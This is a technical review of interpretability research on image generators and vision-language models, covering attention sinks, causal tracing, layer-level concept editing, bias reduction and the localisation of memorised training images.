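Softmax weights have to add up to one, even when a head has nothing useful to read. Heads often put most of their weight on an uninformative token in such cases, called an attention sink. In language models this is typically the first token. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* argues that in Qwen-Image the sinks end up holding the identity of the object, contrary to the expectation that a sink's content doesn't matter.

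Qwen-Image's text encoder is a chat language model, so the software wraps every prompt in a chat template. The denoiser receives the prompt's tokens followed by five fixed ones: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that starts the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. The researchers measured what share of the image tokens' attention to text went to these five.

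| Prompts | Average prompt tokens | Template's share of attention to text | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (short) | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (Chinese) | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
| DPG-Bench (long) | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

The 76% depends heavily on the length of the prompt. On GenEval, the template makes up about 39% of the text tokens, and on long prompts most of the attention goes to the prompt. The ratio per token is more informative than the total, and it hardly changes with prompt length. In FLUX.2, for example, the template gets 92% of the attention to text, but it has 33 tokens against about 8 for the prompt, so the ratio per token is only 3.3.

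The template tokens come after the prompt, so the text encoder could have stored a summary of the prompt in them. To check, the researchers combined one prompt's words with another prompt's template tokens. The images still showed what the words described. They then averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and used this average as the template tokens for 40 other prompts. The resulting images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the normal ones, although in a few cases the object changed or disappeared. The template tokens therefore contain very little information about the prompt when they enter the denoiser.

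### Turning an apple into a banana

To find out which heads carry the object's identity, the researchers ran the model on the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" and copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one head at a time. They ranked the model's 1,440 heads (24 in each of 60 blocks) by how much the image tokens attended to the prompt's words.

Transplanting heads in order, starting with those that attended most to the prompt, moved the image towards a generic portrait of a person, which the model also draws for an empty prompt. If those heads were responsible for the object, a banana should have appeared quickly. Transplanting in the reverse order, starting with the heads that attended *least* to the prompt, produced a banana after about 18% of heads.

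These heads were concentrated at the two ends of the network. Of the first 270, 89 were in the first ten blocks and 85 in the last ten, compared with 45 in each if they were evenly spread. The early heads alone changed the fruit cleanly. The heads in the middle forty blocks changed almost nothing, and the late heads produced a distorted banana.

This is good evidence against using attention to the prompt to find the heads that matter. It's much weaker evidence that the template tokens hold the identity, because the transplant copied the vectors of *all* tokens, including the image tokens. A head that doesn't attend to the prompt may attend to other image patches, and copying its vectors from a banana run then copies parts of the banana's image directly.

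An experiment in the paper's appendix tests the template and prompt tokens separately. Copying only the template tokens' queries, keys and values changed the image drastically once a fraction of the blocks had been swapped, but never produced a banana. Copying only the prompt tokens' vectors left the apple almost unchanged until nearly every block had been swapped, and didn't produce a banana either. If the template tokens stored "banana" on their own, one would expect copying them to move the image at least somewhat towards a banana, but it moved towards the default portrait. The researchers accept that part of the object's identity is in the prompt tokens and especially the image tokens.

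### Blocking one route at a time

The next experiment asked how the template tokens acquire information about the object. The researchers masked attention, which means making chosen scores so low before the softmax that their weights become zero. They did this for the template tokens' queries, in the first block, then the first two, and so on:

- When the template tokens couldn't read the prompt, the apple stayed largely intact.
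- When they couldn't read the image, masking the first block alone had little effect, but the object was gone once the mask covered the first two.

In the first block the image tokens are still pure noise, so they contain no information about an apple. The researchers infer that the image tokens take in the prompt's meaning in block 1, and that the template tokens then read it from the image tokens in block 2. In later blocks, the image tokens could get the object's identity from the template tokens instead of the prompt. This would explain why the heads that read the prompt in those blocks seem to matter so little.

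The order of events fits the data well, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. "An apple" has two tokens, so one mask hides two tokens while the other hides the whole image. A control that hid a random part of the image would help show how much of the damage comes from losing the object and how much from losing most of the tokens. The masking also never stopped the image tokens from attending to the template, which would most directly test whether they depend on it.

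Both the transplant and the masking used a version of Qwen-Image distilled to work in two steps, and the researchers ran only one of those steps. That keeps the experiment simple, but a normal run has many steps in which the model could attend to the prompt again. The 18% figure comes from one pair of fruits. In the appendix, the researchers repeat the transplant with other pairs and on FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, with similar results, but they show example images rather than success rates. The attention pattern doesn't depend on distillation. With the distilled model's normal two steps, the template's share on GenEval was 77%.

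### Removing the heads that read the prompt

The pruning test used full-length runs and many prompts. The researchers removed the heads that attended most to the prompt for only the last 80% of the denoising steps. HPSv3 is an automatic score that approximates human preferences.

| Heads removed | GenEval score | HPSv3 | Joint-attention computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 9.56 | 0% |
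| 216 | 75.8 | 9.47 | 12% |
| 288 | 75.5 | 9.29 | 16% |
| 360 | 74.7 | 8.76 | 20% |
| 400 | 74.0 | 8.44 | 22% |

Removing a quarter of all heads lowered the score on GenEval, which checks whether the right objects, colours and positions appear, by 1.4 points. The preference score fell faster, so the heads contribute something to the image.

The model's GenEval score was 75.5 after removing the 288 heads that attend most to the prompt, 69.6 after removing the 288 that attend most to the template, and 51.3 after removing 288 chosen at random. Heads that attend to the template therefore matter more than heads that attend to the prompt, as the researchers expected, but both groups matter far less than an average head. Removing random heads probably did so much damage because some of them relate image patches to one another. In a separate test, disabling even a small fraction of those heads turned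 the picture into incoherent patches.

The paper goes too far in calling the heads that read the prompt "causally inert". The pruning left them in place for the first 20% of the steps because the object's identity is determined during those steps. The heads could be essential at the start and unnecessary later, much as Stable Diffusion 2.1 could do without cross-attention after the first 10 steps.

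### Suppressing sinks in Stable Diffusion

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, removed the sinks themselves. They don't assume that a sink is any particular token. For each head and step, they average the attention that every token receives,

m_j = (1/N) Σ_i A_ij

where A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, and N is the number of tokens. The token with the highest m_j is the sink, and subtracting 10,000 from its scores before the softmax removes it. In layer 12 of Stable Diffusion 3, the strongest sink received about 9.5% of all attention. Nearly all the sinks were text tokens, but Wu and Summa didn't identify which ones.

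They generated images for the 553 GenEval prompts with and without the sinks, using the same random seeds. Removing the top sink from every head in layer 12 changed the CLIP similarity between image and prompt by −0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007. Removing it in layers 6, 12 and 18 together changed the similarity by 0.0009, which was also not a clear effect. Checking the images with a question-answering model showed no loss either, and the results on Stable Diffusion XL were similar.

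Hiding the top sink from all heads in layer 12 did change the images. It moved them by 0.347 on a perceptual distance scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.053 for hiding a random token. Wu and Summa conclude that sinks affect how an image turns out but aren't necessary for it to match the prompt. The gap may be partly due to the choice of control. If the random tokens came from the whole sequence, over 90% of them would have been image patches, each of which receives very little attention. Hiding random text tokens would be a stricter comparison.

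Hiding more tokens eventually did harm. Hiding 10 lowered a preference score by 0.005 more than hiding random tokens did, and hiding 50 lowered it by 0.020 more, while CLIP similarity stayed stable. CLIP similarity is a fairly coarse measure that could miss a wrong count or a misplaced colour, though it would probably detect a larger change, such as an apple turning into a portrait.

### Diffusion and autoregressive generators compared

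*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, with Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model. Infinity-2B starts with a single token for the whole image and adds finer and finer grids, each building on the earlier stages.

In Infinity-2B, the first token was among the top five sinks in every head, but in the diffusion models it was among them in fewer than 1% of heads. The diffusion models' sinks tended to be text tokens, tokens near the boundary between text and image, or corners of the image. Only 3% to 5% of heads were dominated by a sink, and these were mostly the same heads for short and long prompts.

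Li and colleagues tried three interventions on the 50 heads with the strongest sinks. The table shows the average change across four scores for image quality and fit to the prompt.

| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage attention to the sink tokens | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Keep the attention but set the sinks' values to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
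| Remove the heads | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

In FLUX.1, removing the heads did about 22 times as much damage as steering them away from their sinks. Most of these heads' contribution must therefore come from somewhere other than the sink, so a head can be important even if the token that gets most of its attention isn't.

Removing Infinity-2B's first token throughout generation lowered GenEval from 64.56 to 11.37, while removing it only from the fourth stage onwards lowered the score to 62.90. In FLUX.1, removing three common sink positions throughout the run lowered GenEval from 67.14 to 64.81, and another score for fit to the prompt rose slightly. But Infinity-2B's first token is the coarsest version of the image, and everything else builds on it, so we would expect removing it to severely harm the output even if it attracted no unusual amount of attention. Li and colleagues similarly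 warn against attributing the effect to sink behaviour alone.

Sinks can also depend on the format of the training captions. In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied generators trained on captions with fixed section headings. The heading markers and separators received over 20 times the average attention. With plain prompts without the headings, the image tokens attended less to the text early on and the images got worse. Training from scratch with a gate that suppresses sinks raised the DPG-Bench score on plain prompts only from 55.5 to 59.0. The original model scored 78.6 with structured prompts, but these were also more detailed, so format doesn't explain the whole gap.

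### Do the results conflict?

The claim that template tokens maintain the object's identity seems to contradict the finding that sinks are dispensable. Some of the difference is probably real. Stable Diffusion 3 gets its text from CLIP and T5, which don't use a chat template, so it has no direct equivalent of Qwen-Image's five tokens. (Even padding tokens can have object-shaped maps there, as *Seg4Diff* found, so the absence of a template doesn't guarantee that its sinks are empty.)

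The interventions also differ a lot. Wu and Summa's main tests hid one token per head in one to three layers. If several tokens hold the same information and many layers can read it, hiding one token in a few layers shouldn't matter much. The masking in Qwen-Image instead prevented all five template tokens from acquiring the information. Stable Diffusion 3 might well lose objects under an equally broad intervention, or Qwen-Image might tolerate a narrow one. To find out, someone would have to hide the same share of attention, in the same share of layers, in both models.

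The pruning results conflict more directly. In Z-Image, removing the 50 heads with the strongest sinks lowered the GenEval score by 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 for random heads and 1.9 for those with the weakest sinks. In Qwen-Image, removing the heads that attend most to the template did far less damage than removing random ones. The tests ranked heads differently, since Li and colleagues looked for concentration on any single token, including image corners. The Qwen-Image test also removed nearly six times as many heads and did not prune during the early steps. The difference in Z-Image is small, and I would not be surprised if removing a different number of heads reversed it.

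In other models, attention has been a good guide to what the model uses. In the small generators that Wang and colleagues trained with fixed word embeddings, only the head that read the spatial relation mattered much for spatial accuracy. Blocking any other head's access to the relation words made almost no difference. The fixed embeddings left the information few other routes, whereas in Qwen-Image it can pass through the prompt, the template and the image.

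### An order for the checks

For a new model, it makes sense to start with quick checks that can rule out an explanation early, and to leave more elaborate interventions until there is something specific to test.

1. *Controls.* Run the modified code with the intervention switched off and confirm that the images are identical pixel for pixel, as Wu and Summa did. Generate the same prompts with several seeds to see how much the images vary anyway. Count the attention to prompt words, template tokens and padding separately, and divide by the number of tokens in each group. Then force uniform weights. If the output hardly changes, the pattern of attention can't explain much.
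2. *Ablation.* Remove the heads or tokens that the weights pick out, and compare the result with removing the same number at random and from the bottom of the ranking. The random choices should be of the same kind, so text tokens need other text tokens as their control. Try several budgets, and test early and late steps separately. This shows whether the output depends on the component, but not what information the component holds.
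3. *Transplant.* Copy the component's vectors from a run with a different prompt and the same starting noise. If a banana appears, the copied vectors were enough to specify one. If the apple merely disappears, the transplant may just have disrupted the model. Copy text and image tokens separately, and count successes over many pairs of objects.
4. *Masking.* Once a transplant has shown which tokens carry the information, block one route into them at a time, adding one layer at a time, to find out where it came from. Then block the routes out of them to check that the rest of the model uses it. Each mask needs a control that hides a similar amount of attention.

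## Locating and editing the layers that hold a concept

The fruit transplant in Qwen-Image copied vectors between two prompts one head at a time. Researchers have run similar experiments on whole layers, often with the goal of editing the model. If two or three layers supply Van Gogh's style, a developer could remove it by changing only those layers. Artists might ask for their own styles to be removed this way, and the same approach could correct an outdated fact, such as who the US president is.

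### Causal tracing

Causal tracing comes from research on language models, where it pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network as the place that holds facts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the caption "a house in the style of Van Gogh", it works like this:

1. *Clean run.* Generate the image normally and save every layer's activations.
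2. *Corrupted run.* Add random noise to the embeddings of the words "Van Gogh" and generate again. The style disappears.
3. *Restored run.* Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one layer's activations with the saved ones at every denoising step.
4. Use CLIP to score how well each image matches the caption. The layer's effect is the difference between the restored and corrupted scores.

Suppose the corrupted image scores 0.20. If restoring one layer raises the score to 0.28 and restoring another raises it to 0.21, the layers' effects are 0.08 and 0.01.

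Basu and colleagues traced 70 layers of the denoiser with 168 captions about objects, 560 about styles, 560 about colours and 56 about actions. Many layers could restore a concept, and which ones did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored only styles, and a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, which is surprising because the text enters the denoiser through them.

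Part of this spread may come from the method, since copying a layer's activations can copy part of the picture, as in the fruit transplant. In a further test, Basu and colleagues replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one, and restoring one convolutional block still brought the object back. The block's activations evidently contained the object, but this doesn't show that the model stores what an apple looks like in the block's weights.

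The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Of its 24 layers (12 attention and 12 feed-forward), only the first attention layer mattered for any of the four attributes, and only at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh". The test favors early layers because every later layer can build on the correction, but the result still gives developers a single small layer to edit.

### Swapping the prompt at a few layers

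*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found the same single layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but no such layer in two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5. No layer in DeepFloyd's denoiser had a strong effect either.

They therefore tried a different intervention, called LocoGen. Instead of damaging the prompt everywhere and repairing one layer, it leaves the prompt intact and changes what a few cross-attention layers receive:

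1. Write pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a painting".
2. Choose m adjacent cross-attention layers. Give them the second prompt and give all the other layers the first.
3. Generate images and average their CLIP similarity to the first prompt.
4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat. The window with the lowest similarity controls the concept.
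5. Use the smallest m for which some window passes a chosen threshold.

For facts, the method looks for the *highest* similarity to the second prompt, which gives the correct answer ("Joe Biden" for "The President of the United States", at the time). Considering only adjacent layers keeps the search manageable. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 66 windows of five adjacent layers but about 12 million ways to choose any five. But the search can't find a concept that depends on two distant layers.

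The table shows where each controlling window starts.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 22 | varies | varies | varies |

The windows are two layers wide in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three to five in Stable Diffusion XL. In the smaller models, they lie in the middle of the network, where the image is only 8 or 16 positions per side. OVAM's best word maps also came from the 16 × 16 layers.

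OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from another generator, Midjourney. The same layers hold concepts in OpenJourney as in Stable Diffusion, and Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the locations depend more on architecture than on training data. But OpenJourney also started from Stable Diffusion's weights, so the locations could equally come from the original training.

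In DeepFloyd, the layers that held a concept depended on the prompt. Van Gogh's style was in a window starting at layer 12 and Monet's in one starting at layer 16, while knowledge of the US president was at layer 12 and of the British monarch at layer 6. A developer would have to search again for every artist.

To check the locations, five people compared 132 pairs of images made with and without the swap. They rated the change in the concept from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Basu and colleagues report that 92.58% of ratings confirmed an effect, but this counts everything above 1. The full distribution is less impressive for styles:

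| Rating | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| 3 or higher | 64% | 81% | 96% |
| 4 or higher | 38% | 62% | 87% |
| 5 | 14% | 39% | 59% |

So the located layers usually influence a style, but other layers often preserve some of it.

The two studies seem to conflict on cross-attention, which hardly mattered in the first but was decisive in the second, probably because they test different things. Tracing tests whether one layer is enough to restore Van Gogh's style while the rest of the model receives a damaged prompt. Swapping tests whether the style remains when a few layers don't receive his name. The model may need a layer that can't produce the style alone.

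### Editing the weights in one step

Swapping changes a single run. To make the change permanent, Basu and colleagues rewrite the key and value matrices in the located layers, a method they call LocoEdit. They look for a new matrix W whose output for "Van Gogh" matches the old matrix Ŵ's output for "painting".

They collect N pairs of prompts and take the embedding of the last subject token from each. The embeddings with the concept form the rows of a matrix X, and those without it form the rows of X′. The new matrix should minimise

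‖XW − X′Ŵ‖² + λ‖W − Ŵ‖²

The first term is the gap between what the new matrix produces for "Van Gogh" and what the old one produced for "painting". The second is a penalty for moving away from the old weights, and λ sets its strength. Both terms are squares, so the minimum is where the derivative is zero:

2Xᵀ(XW − X′Ŵ) + 2λ(W − Ŵ) = 0

Moving everything that contains W to one side gives (XᵀX + λI)W = XᵀX′Ŵ + λŴ, and therefore

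W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(XᵀX′Ŵ + λŴ)

The penalty also guarantees that the inverse exists, even when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. The solution for each matrix can be computed directly, without training.

Suppose we have one pair of prompts, where each embedding has two numbers and each value has one. Let "Gogh" be (1, 1) and "painting" be (1, 0), so that the second number marks Van Gogh. The old matrix is the column (2, 4), which gives "Gogh" a value of 2 + 4 = 6 and "painting" a value of 2. We want "Gogh" to get 2 as well.

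With λ = 2, XᵀX + λI has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the right-hand side is (6, 10). The solution is W = (1, 3), which gives "Gogh" a value of 4, halfway to the target. With λ = 0.01, the setting Basu and colleagues used, W is about (0.01, 2.01) and the value for "Gogh" is 2.02.

Unfortunately, "painting" now gets 0.01 instead of 2. The equation only included a target for (1, 1), so solving it changed both numbers in W, including the one that "painting" uses. Adding a second pair that maps "painting" to itself fixes this. W becomes about (1.96, 0.08), which gives "Gogh" 2.04 and "painting" 1.96.

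Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so two unrelated words usually overlap less than in this example. Basu and colleagues tested for side effects with 320 everyday prompts. The average CLIP score fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after style edits and to 29.40 after object edits, so the damage was small in both cases.

The 2023 study had used almost the same equation on the text encoder. It rewrote the output matrix of the first attention layer in under a second. When the edits corrected outdated facts, the images' similarity to the wrong answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to the right one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. A single edit also removed the styles of 50 artists, lowering the images' average similarity to the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

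LocoEdit performed about as well as this earlier edit on styles, better on facts and slightly worse on objects. It failed on DeepFloyd, producing meaningless images. Basu and colleagues attribute this failure to the text encoder. The edit changes only the last subject token, which works with CLIP's one-way attention. With T5, information about Van Gogh also ends up in later tokens, which the edit doesn't change.

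They also tried switching off individual neurons, which is more precise than rewriting whole matrices. In the located layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, they ranked the 1,280 neurons by how much each one's response differed between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off the top 50 to 100 weakened or removed the artist's style, but switching off more also harmed the image.

### Blocks in diffusion transformers

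Searching every window is slow. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) instead used attention to choose the blocks and a prompt swap to check the choice. They studied PixArt-α (28 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks), which have cross-attention, and FLUX (57 blocks), which has joint attention.

Instead of relying on attention weights alone, the method measures how much each word adds to the image's vectors. The contribution of word j to image position i is

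‖Σ_h a_ij v_j W_o‖

where, for each head h, a_ij is the attention weight, v_j the word's value and W_o the output matrix. With a single head, a word with a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 1 contributes 0.5. Another with a weight of only 0.1 but an output of length 10 contributes 1.

Zarei and colleagues average this over positions, prompts and random seeds, then select the blocks with the highest totals. To check the selection, they replace the prompt "the Batman walking through a desert" with "a character walking through a desert" in those blocks only. In FLUX, they do this by running both prompts and overwriting the text vectors that enter the chosen blocks with those from the second prompt.

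The number of blocks that held a concept depended on both the model and the concept. SANA concentrated most concepts in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread them out. In FLUX, swapping the prompt in the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, celebrities and landmarks much more readily than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough for about 80% of the artists tested, but Picasso typically took six to eight and Van Gogh about 12. Generalizing from one famous artist to how a model represents style is therefore risky.

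In PixArt-α, the quick ranking did nearly as well as testing all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks. The best window lowered a style-similarity score from 0.848 to 0.767. The six blocks with the highest contributions lowered it to 0.778, with about a twenty-eighth of the computation. It would help to know how much six random blocks lower the score.

### Words drawn inside the picture

A word on a shop sign is a convenient concept to trace because software can read it in the generated image. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts that differed only in the quoted word. They saved the text's keys and values from one prompt's run and copied them into the other's, one attention layer at a time. This method also works for joint attention, because the saved vectors have already passed through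 the earlier blocks.

They found three important layers in Stable Diffusion XL and one each in DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 3. The table shows how well the letters in the image matched the old and new words before and after copying. The score is a character-level F1, so even unrelated words score above zero.

| Model | Layers found | Share of parameters | Old word | New word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
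| Stable Diffusion XL | 55–57 of 70 | 0.61% | 0.35 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.32 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 17 of 22 | 0.21% | 0.55 → 0.26 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10 of 24 | 0.23% | 0.54 → 0.27 | 0.23 → 0.33 |

In DeepFloyd, the new word came out almost as well as the old one had. In Stable Diffusion 3, copying mostly destroyed the old word without fully producing the new one. Results were better on simple prompts for signs, where the new word scored 0.68. A variant of Prompt-to-Prompt, which isn't limited to one layer, reached 0.90 but changed the rest of the picture more. Staniszewski and colleagues say that less than 1% of the parameters influence the text in the image, a claim that seems too strong for Stable Diffusion 3.

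There is better evidence that these layers specialise. When the copied prompt had a different scene as well as a different word, the word changed but the scene didn't. In Stable Diffusion 3, the images had a similarity of 0.68 to the original scene and 0.45 to the scene in the copied prompt. The layer is also close to layer 9, where *Seg4Diff* found the best alignment between words and objects.

This specialisation is useful for filtering. Staniszewski and colleagues took 400 prompts that asked for an offensive word and replaced it with a harmless one in only the located layers. In Stable Diffusion 3, the average toxicity of the text in the images was 0.018, compared with 0.015 when they replaced the word in every layer. Changing only the located layer preserved much more of the original picture.

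### Stereotypes

Prompts about occupations often produce people of one gender or race, even though the prompt mentions neither. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairFlow*, looked for the layers responsible in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race, and ran both from the same noise. Early in generation, they copied one layer's output for the image tokens from the second run into the first. A layer's score is

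C(l) = 1 − LPIPS(patched image, second image)

where LPIPS is a perceptual distance. The highest scores were at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX, and at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3.

Layers 9 and 10, which stood out in the other studies of Stable Diffusion 3, aren't on the list. Demographic attributes may enter at other layers, but the difference could also come from the LPIPS score. It counts any resemblance to the second image, including its pose and background, and copying image tokens transfers these too. Repeating the test with pairs that differ in something unrelated, such as shirt colour, would show whether the listed layers are specific to gender and race.

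Chen and colleagues then examined attention in these layers. In FLUX, layer 18 transferred the most information from an explicit gender or race word into the image, while layer 54 mainly spread information across the image. Layer 26 had little attention activity of either kind, and they can only guess that feed-forward layers account for its role.

They also found that the text tokens of a neutral prompt soon became more similar to those of the stereotyped prompt than to those of its opposite. They infer a feedback loop in which the emerging image influences the text tokens, which in turn influence the image. The similarity alone is weak evidence for a loop, since the text encoder could have placed the occupation closer to the stereotype from the start. Preventing the text tokens from attending to the image would test for the loop directly.

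To reduce the bias, they learn a vector for each located layer that moves the image tokens from one group towards the other. During the early steps, they add the vector and rescale the result to its original length. They learned the vectors from 30 occupations and tested them on 100 others. They report more balanced images in both models, with little loss of quality.

### Memorised training images

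Sometimes a prompt makes a generator reproduce a training image almost exactly, which can violate privacy or copyright. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced this to a small number of neurons in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention value layers. Its method, NeMo, first selects neurons with unusually high activations for a memorised prompt, then keeps those that affect the copying when tested individually. Switching these neurons off usually stops the copying.

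*Finding NeMo* searched for memorisation only in the value layers of the first seven of 16 cross-attention layers. It justifies this partly by showing that switching off value layers hardly affects how well an image matches its prompt, whereas switching off some key layers affects it a lot. That makes value layers a safe place to intervene, but it doesn't rule out memorisation elsewhere.

All five NeMo researchers later co-wrote *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2025), which rejects NeMo's main assumption. The team disabled the neurons NeMo had found, then used gradient descent to search for a different text embedding that would still produce the image. They repeated the search after pruning with Wanda, which removes 1% of the weights in certain feed-forward layers. The table gives the share of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

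| | Original caption | Optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised images, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised images, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Images the model had not memorised | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a necessary control because, with enough optimisation, an embedding could describe any picture in detail, whether or not the model had memorised it. The search took only 50 steps for memorised images, but it took over 500 to reliably reproduce an image the model hadn't memorised.

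Kowalczuk and colleagues give three further reasons to doubt that memorisation is local:

- *Many embeddings work.* They started from 100 random embeddings and found 100 that produced the same memorised image. These were even more spread out than the random starting points.
- *The activations differ.* In the layers that NeMo examines, these 100 embeddings produced activations about as different from one another as the captions of 100 different memorised images did.
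- *The selected weights differ.* Wanda's choices for two embeddings of the same image overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo's overlapped by more than 80% in most layers, but this is misleading because a layer counted as perfect agreement when NeMo selected nothing there.

These results show that pruning leaves the image in the model, but NeMo's neurons could still be the main route from the original caption to the image. Blocking that route has some value because ordinary users type words rather than optimised embeddings. It isn't enough for a model whose weights are public, since anyone can search for another route.

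Kowalczuk and colleagues got better results by changing the whole model. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that made the model copy a memorised image, then trained it to respond to them with similar but different images. After five passes through the data, optimised embeddings could reproduce only 2% of the memorised images, and general image quality had not declined. Fine-tuning through small added matrices (LoRA) didn't work, which also suggests that the information is spread widely through the model.

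*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) supports the local view. It selects a few heads for each prompt and reports that they contain 61% of NeMo's neurons, or 77% in the first four layers. Judging these figures requires knowing how many of those neurons the same number of random heads would contain. The agreement also doesn't answer the main objection, because both methods start from the original captions and the other embeddings may use different heads.

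### Does finding a layer help to edit it?

A successful edit doesn't confirm that researchers found the right layer, though they often treat it as if it does. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, or whether the edited location is necessary or the best one. The paper found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit language models, and that edits at other layers could work better.

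In image generators, finding the layers that control a concept has only sometimes predicted where an edit would work. Basu and colleagues tried the same edit on all 12 attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, and it worked only in the first, the one that tracing had identified. In DeepFloyd, swapping the prompt sent to particular layers showed which ones controlled each concept, but editing those layers failed. Swapping the prompt changes every token a layer receives, while the edit changed the layer's response to only one token, so the swap could work where the edit didn't.

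Removing a concept doesn't seem to require editing one particular location. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a developer can remove Van Gogh's style about equally well by editing the first attention layer of the text encoder or two cross-attention layers in the denoiser. Both are on the path from the prompt to the image, and interrupting that path at either point changes the result. A concept that appears to have been removed can also remain in the model and return with a different input.

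It is harder to say whether the located layers are the best place to edit. Zarei and colleagues removed artists' styles from PixArt-α by fine-tuning only five of its 28 blocks. This worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them, preserved other styles better and used about 30% less memory. Staniszewski and colleagues improved the lettering in Stable Diffusion XL by training three layers, while training every cross-attention layer eventually made the images less varied. But training fewer layers may do less damage regardless of which layers are chosen, and these results lack a comparison with the same number of layers chosen at random.

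## Tracing image and sound through models that answer in text

In causal tracing of image generators, researchers corrupt the prompt and look for layers that can restore the generated image. For models that answer questions about images, they corrupt the input image instead and look for layers that can restore the answer. Cross-attention in these models also runs in the opposite direction, with text tokens attending to the image.

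### Causal tracing in BLIP

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first causal tracing tool for a model of this kind, BLIP. BLIP's image encoder turns a picture into 577 vectors. A 12-layer question encoder processes the question and reads those vectors through cross-attention. The answer decoder works only from the question encoder's output, so any visual information it gets has come through cross-attention.

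The method uses the same clean, corrupted and restored runs as in Stable Diffusion. Suppose BLIP is given a picture of a brown cow and the question "What colour is the animal?" Multiplying the image vectors by random noise makes the answer wrong. Restoring one token's vector at one layer of the question encoder may recover some of the lost probability of "brown". The score is the fraction recovered, (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

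If the probabilities are 0.80 in the clean run, 0.20 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run, the recovery is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The same procedure works for the answer decoder.

Palit and colleagues used colour questions because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly, compared with 26% of location questions and 3% of counting questions, for which it tended to write digits while the dataset used words. Averaged over 200 questions, only the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the decoder had a clear effect. The researchers suggest that BLIP may process image and text separately until the end, or that the last layers may override weaker effects from earlier ones.

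The design of the test may also explain the result. Every layer of the question encoder attends to the image again, so if we restore the vector for "animal" at layer 4, the later layers still add information from the damaged image. A vector restored at the last layer avoids this because no layers follow it. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, where the noise entered only once, the test was biased toward early layers instead.

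### Replacing noise with a second picture

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, including Palit, blamed the noise in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2025). Noise produces vectors unlike any the model processed in training, so later layers may be reacting to strange input rather than to missing information. Earlier research on language models had found that this can give illusory results. Noise also destroys all the information in the picture at once, which makes it hard to tell what information restoring a layer recovered.

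NOTICE corrupts the image by swapping in a second real picture that differs in one concept, rather than adding noise. For a puppy lying on grass, the corrupted input is a goat lying on grass. The two pictures form a *semantic image pair*. To corrupt the text, the method keeps the picture and replaces both answer options in the question with wrong ones of the same length in tokens. The researchers tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B on three datasets, turning each item into a question such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

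| Dataset | What differs within a pair | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Subject, verb or object | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | State of an object, such as "modern" or "ancient" | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | Emotion | 66.1% | 79.3% |

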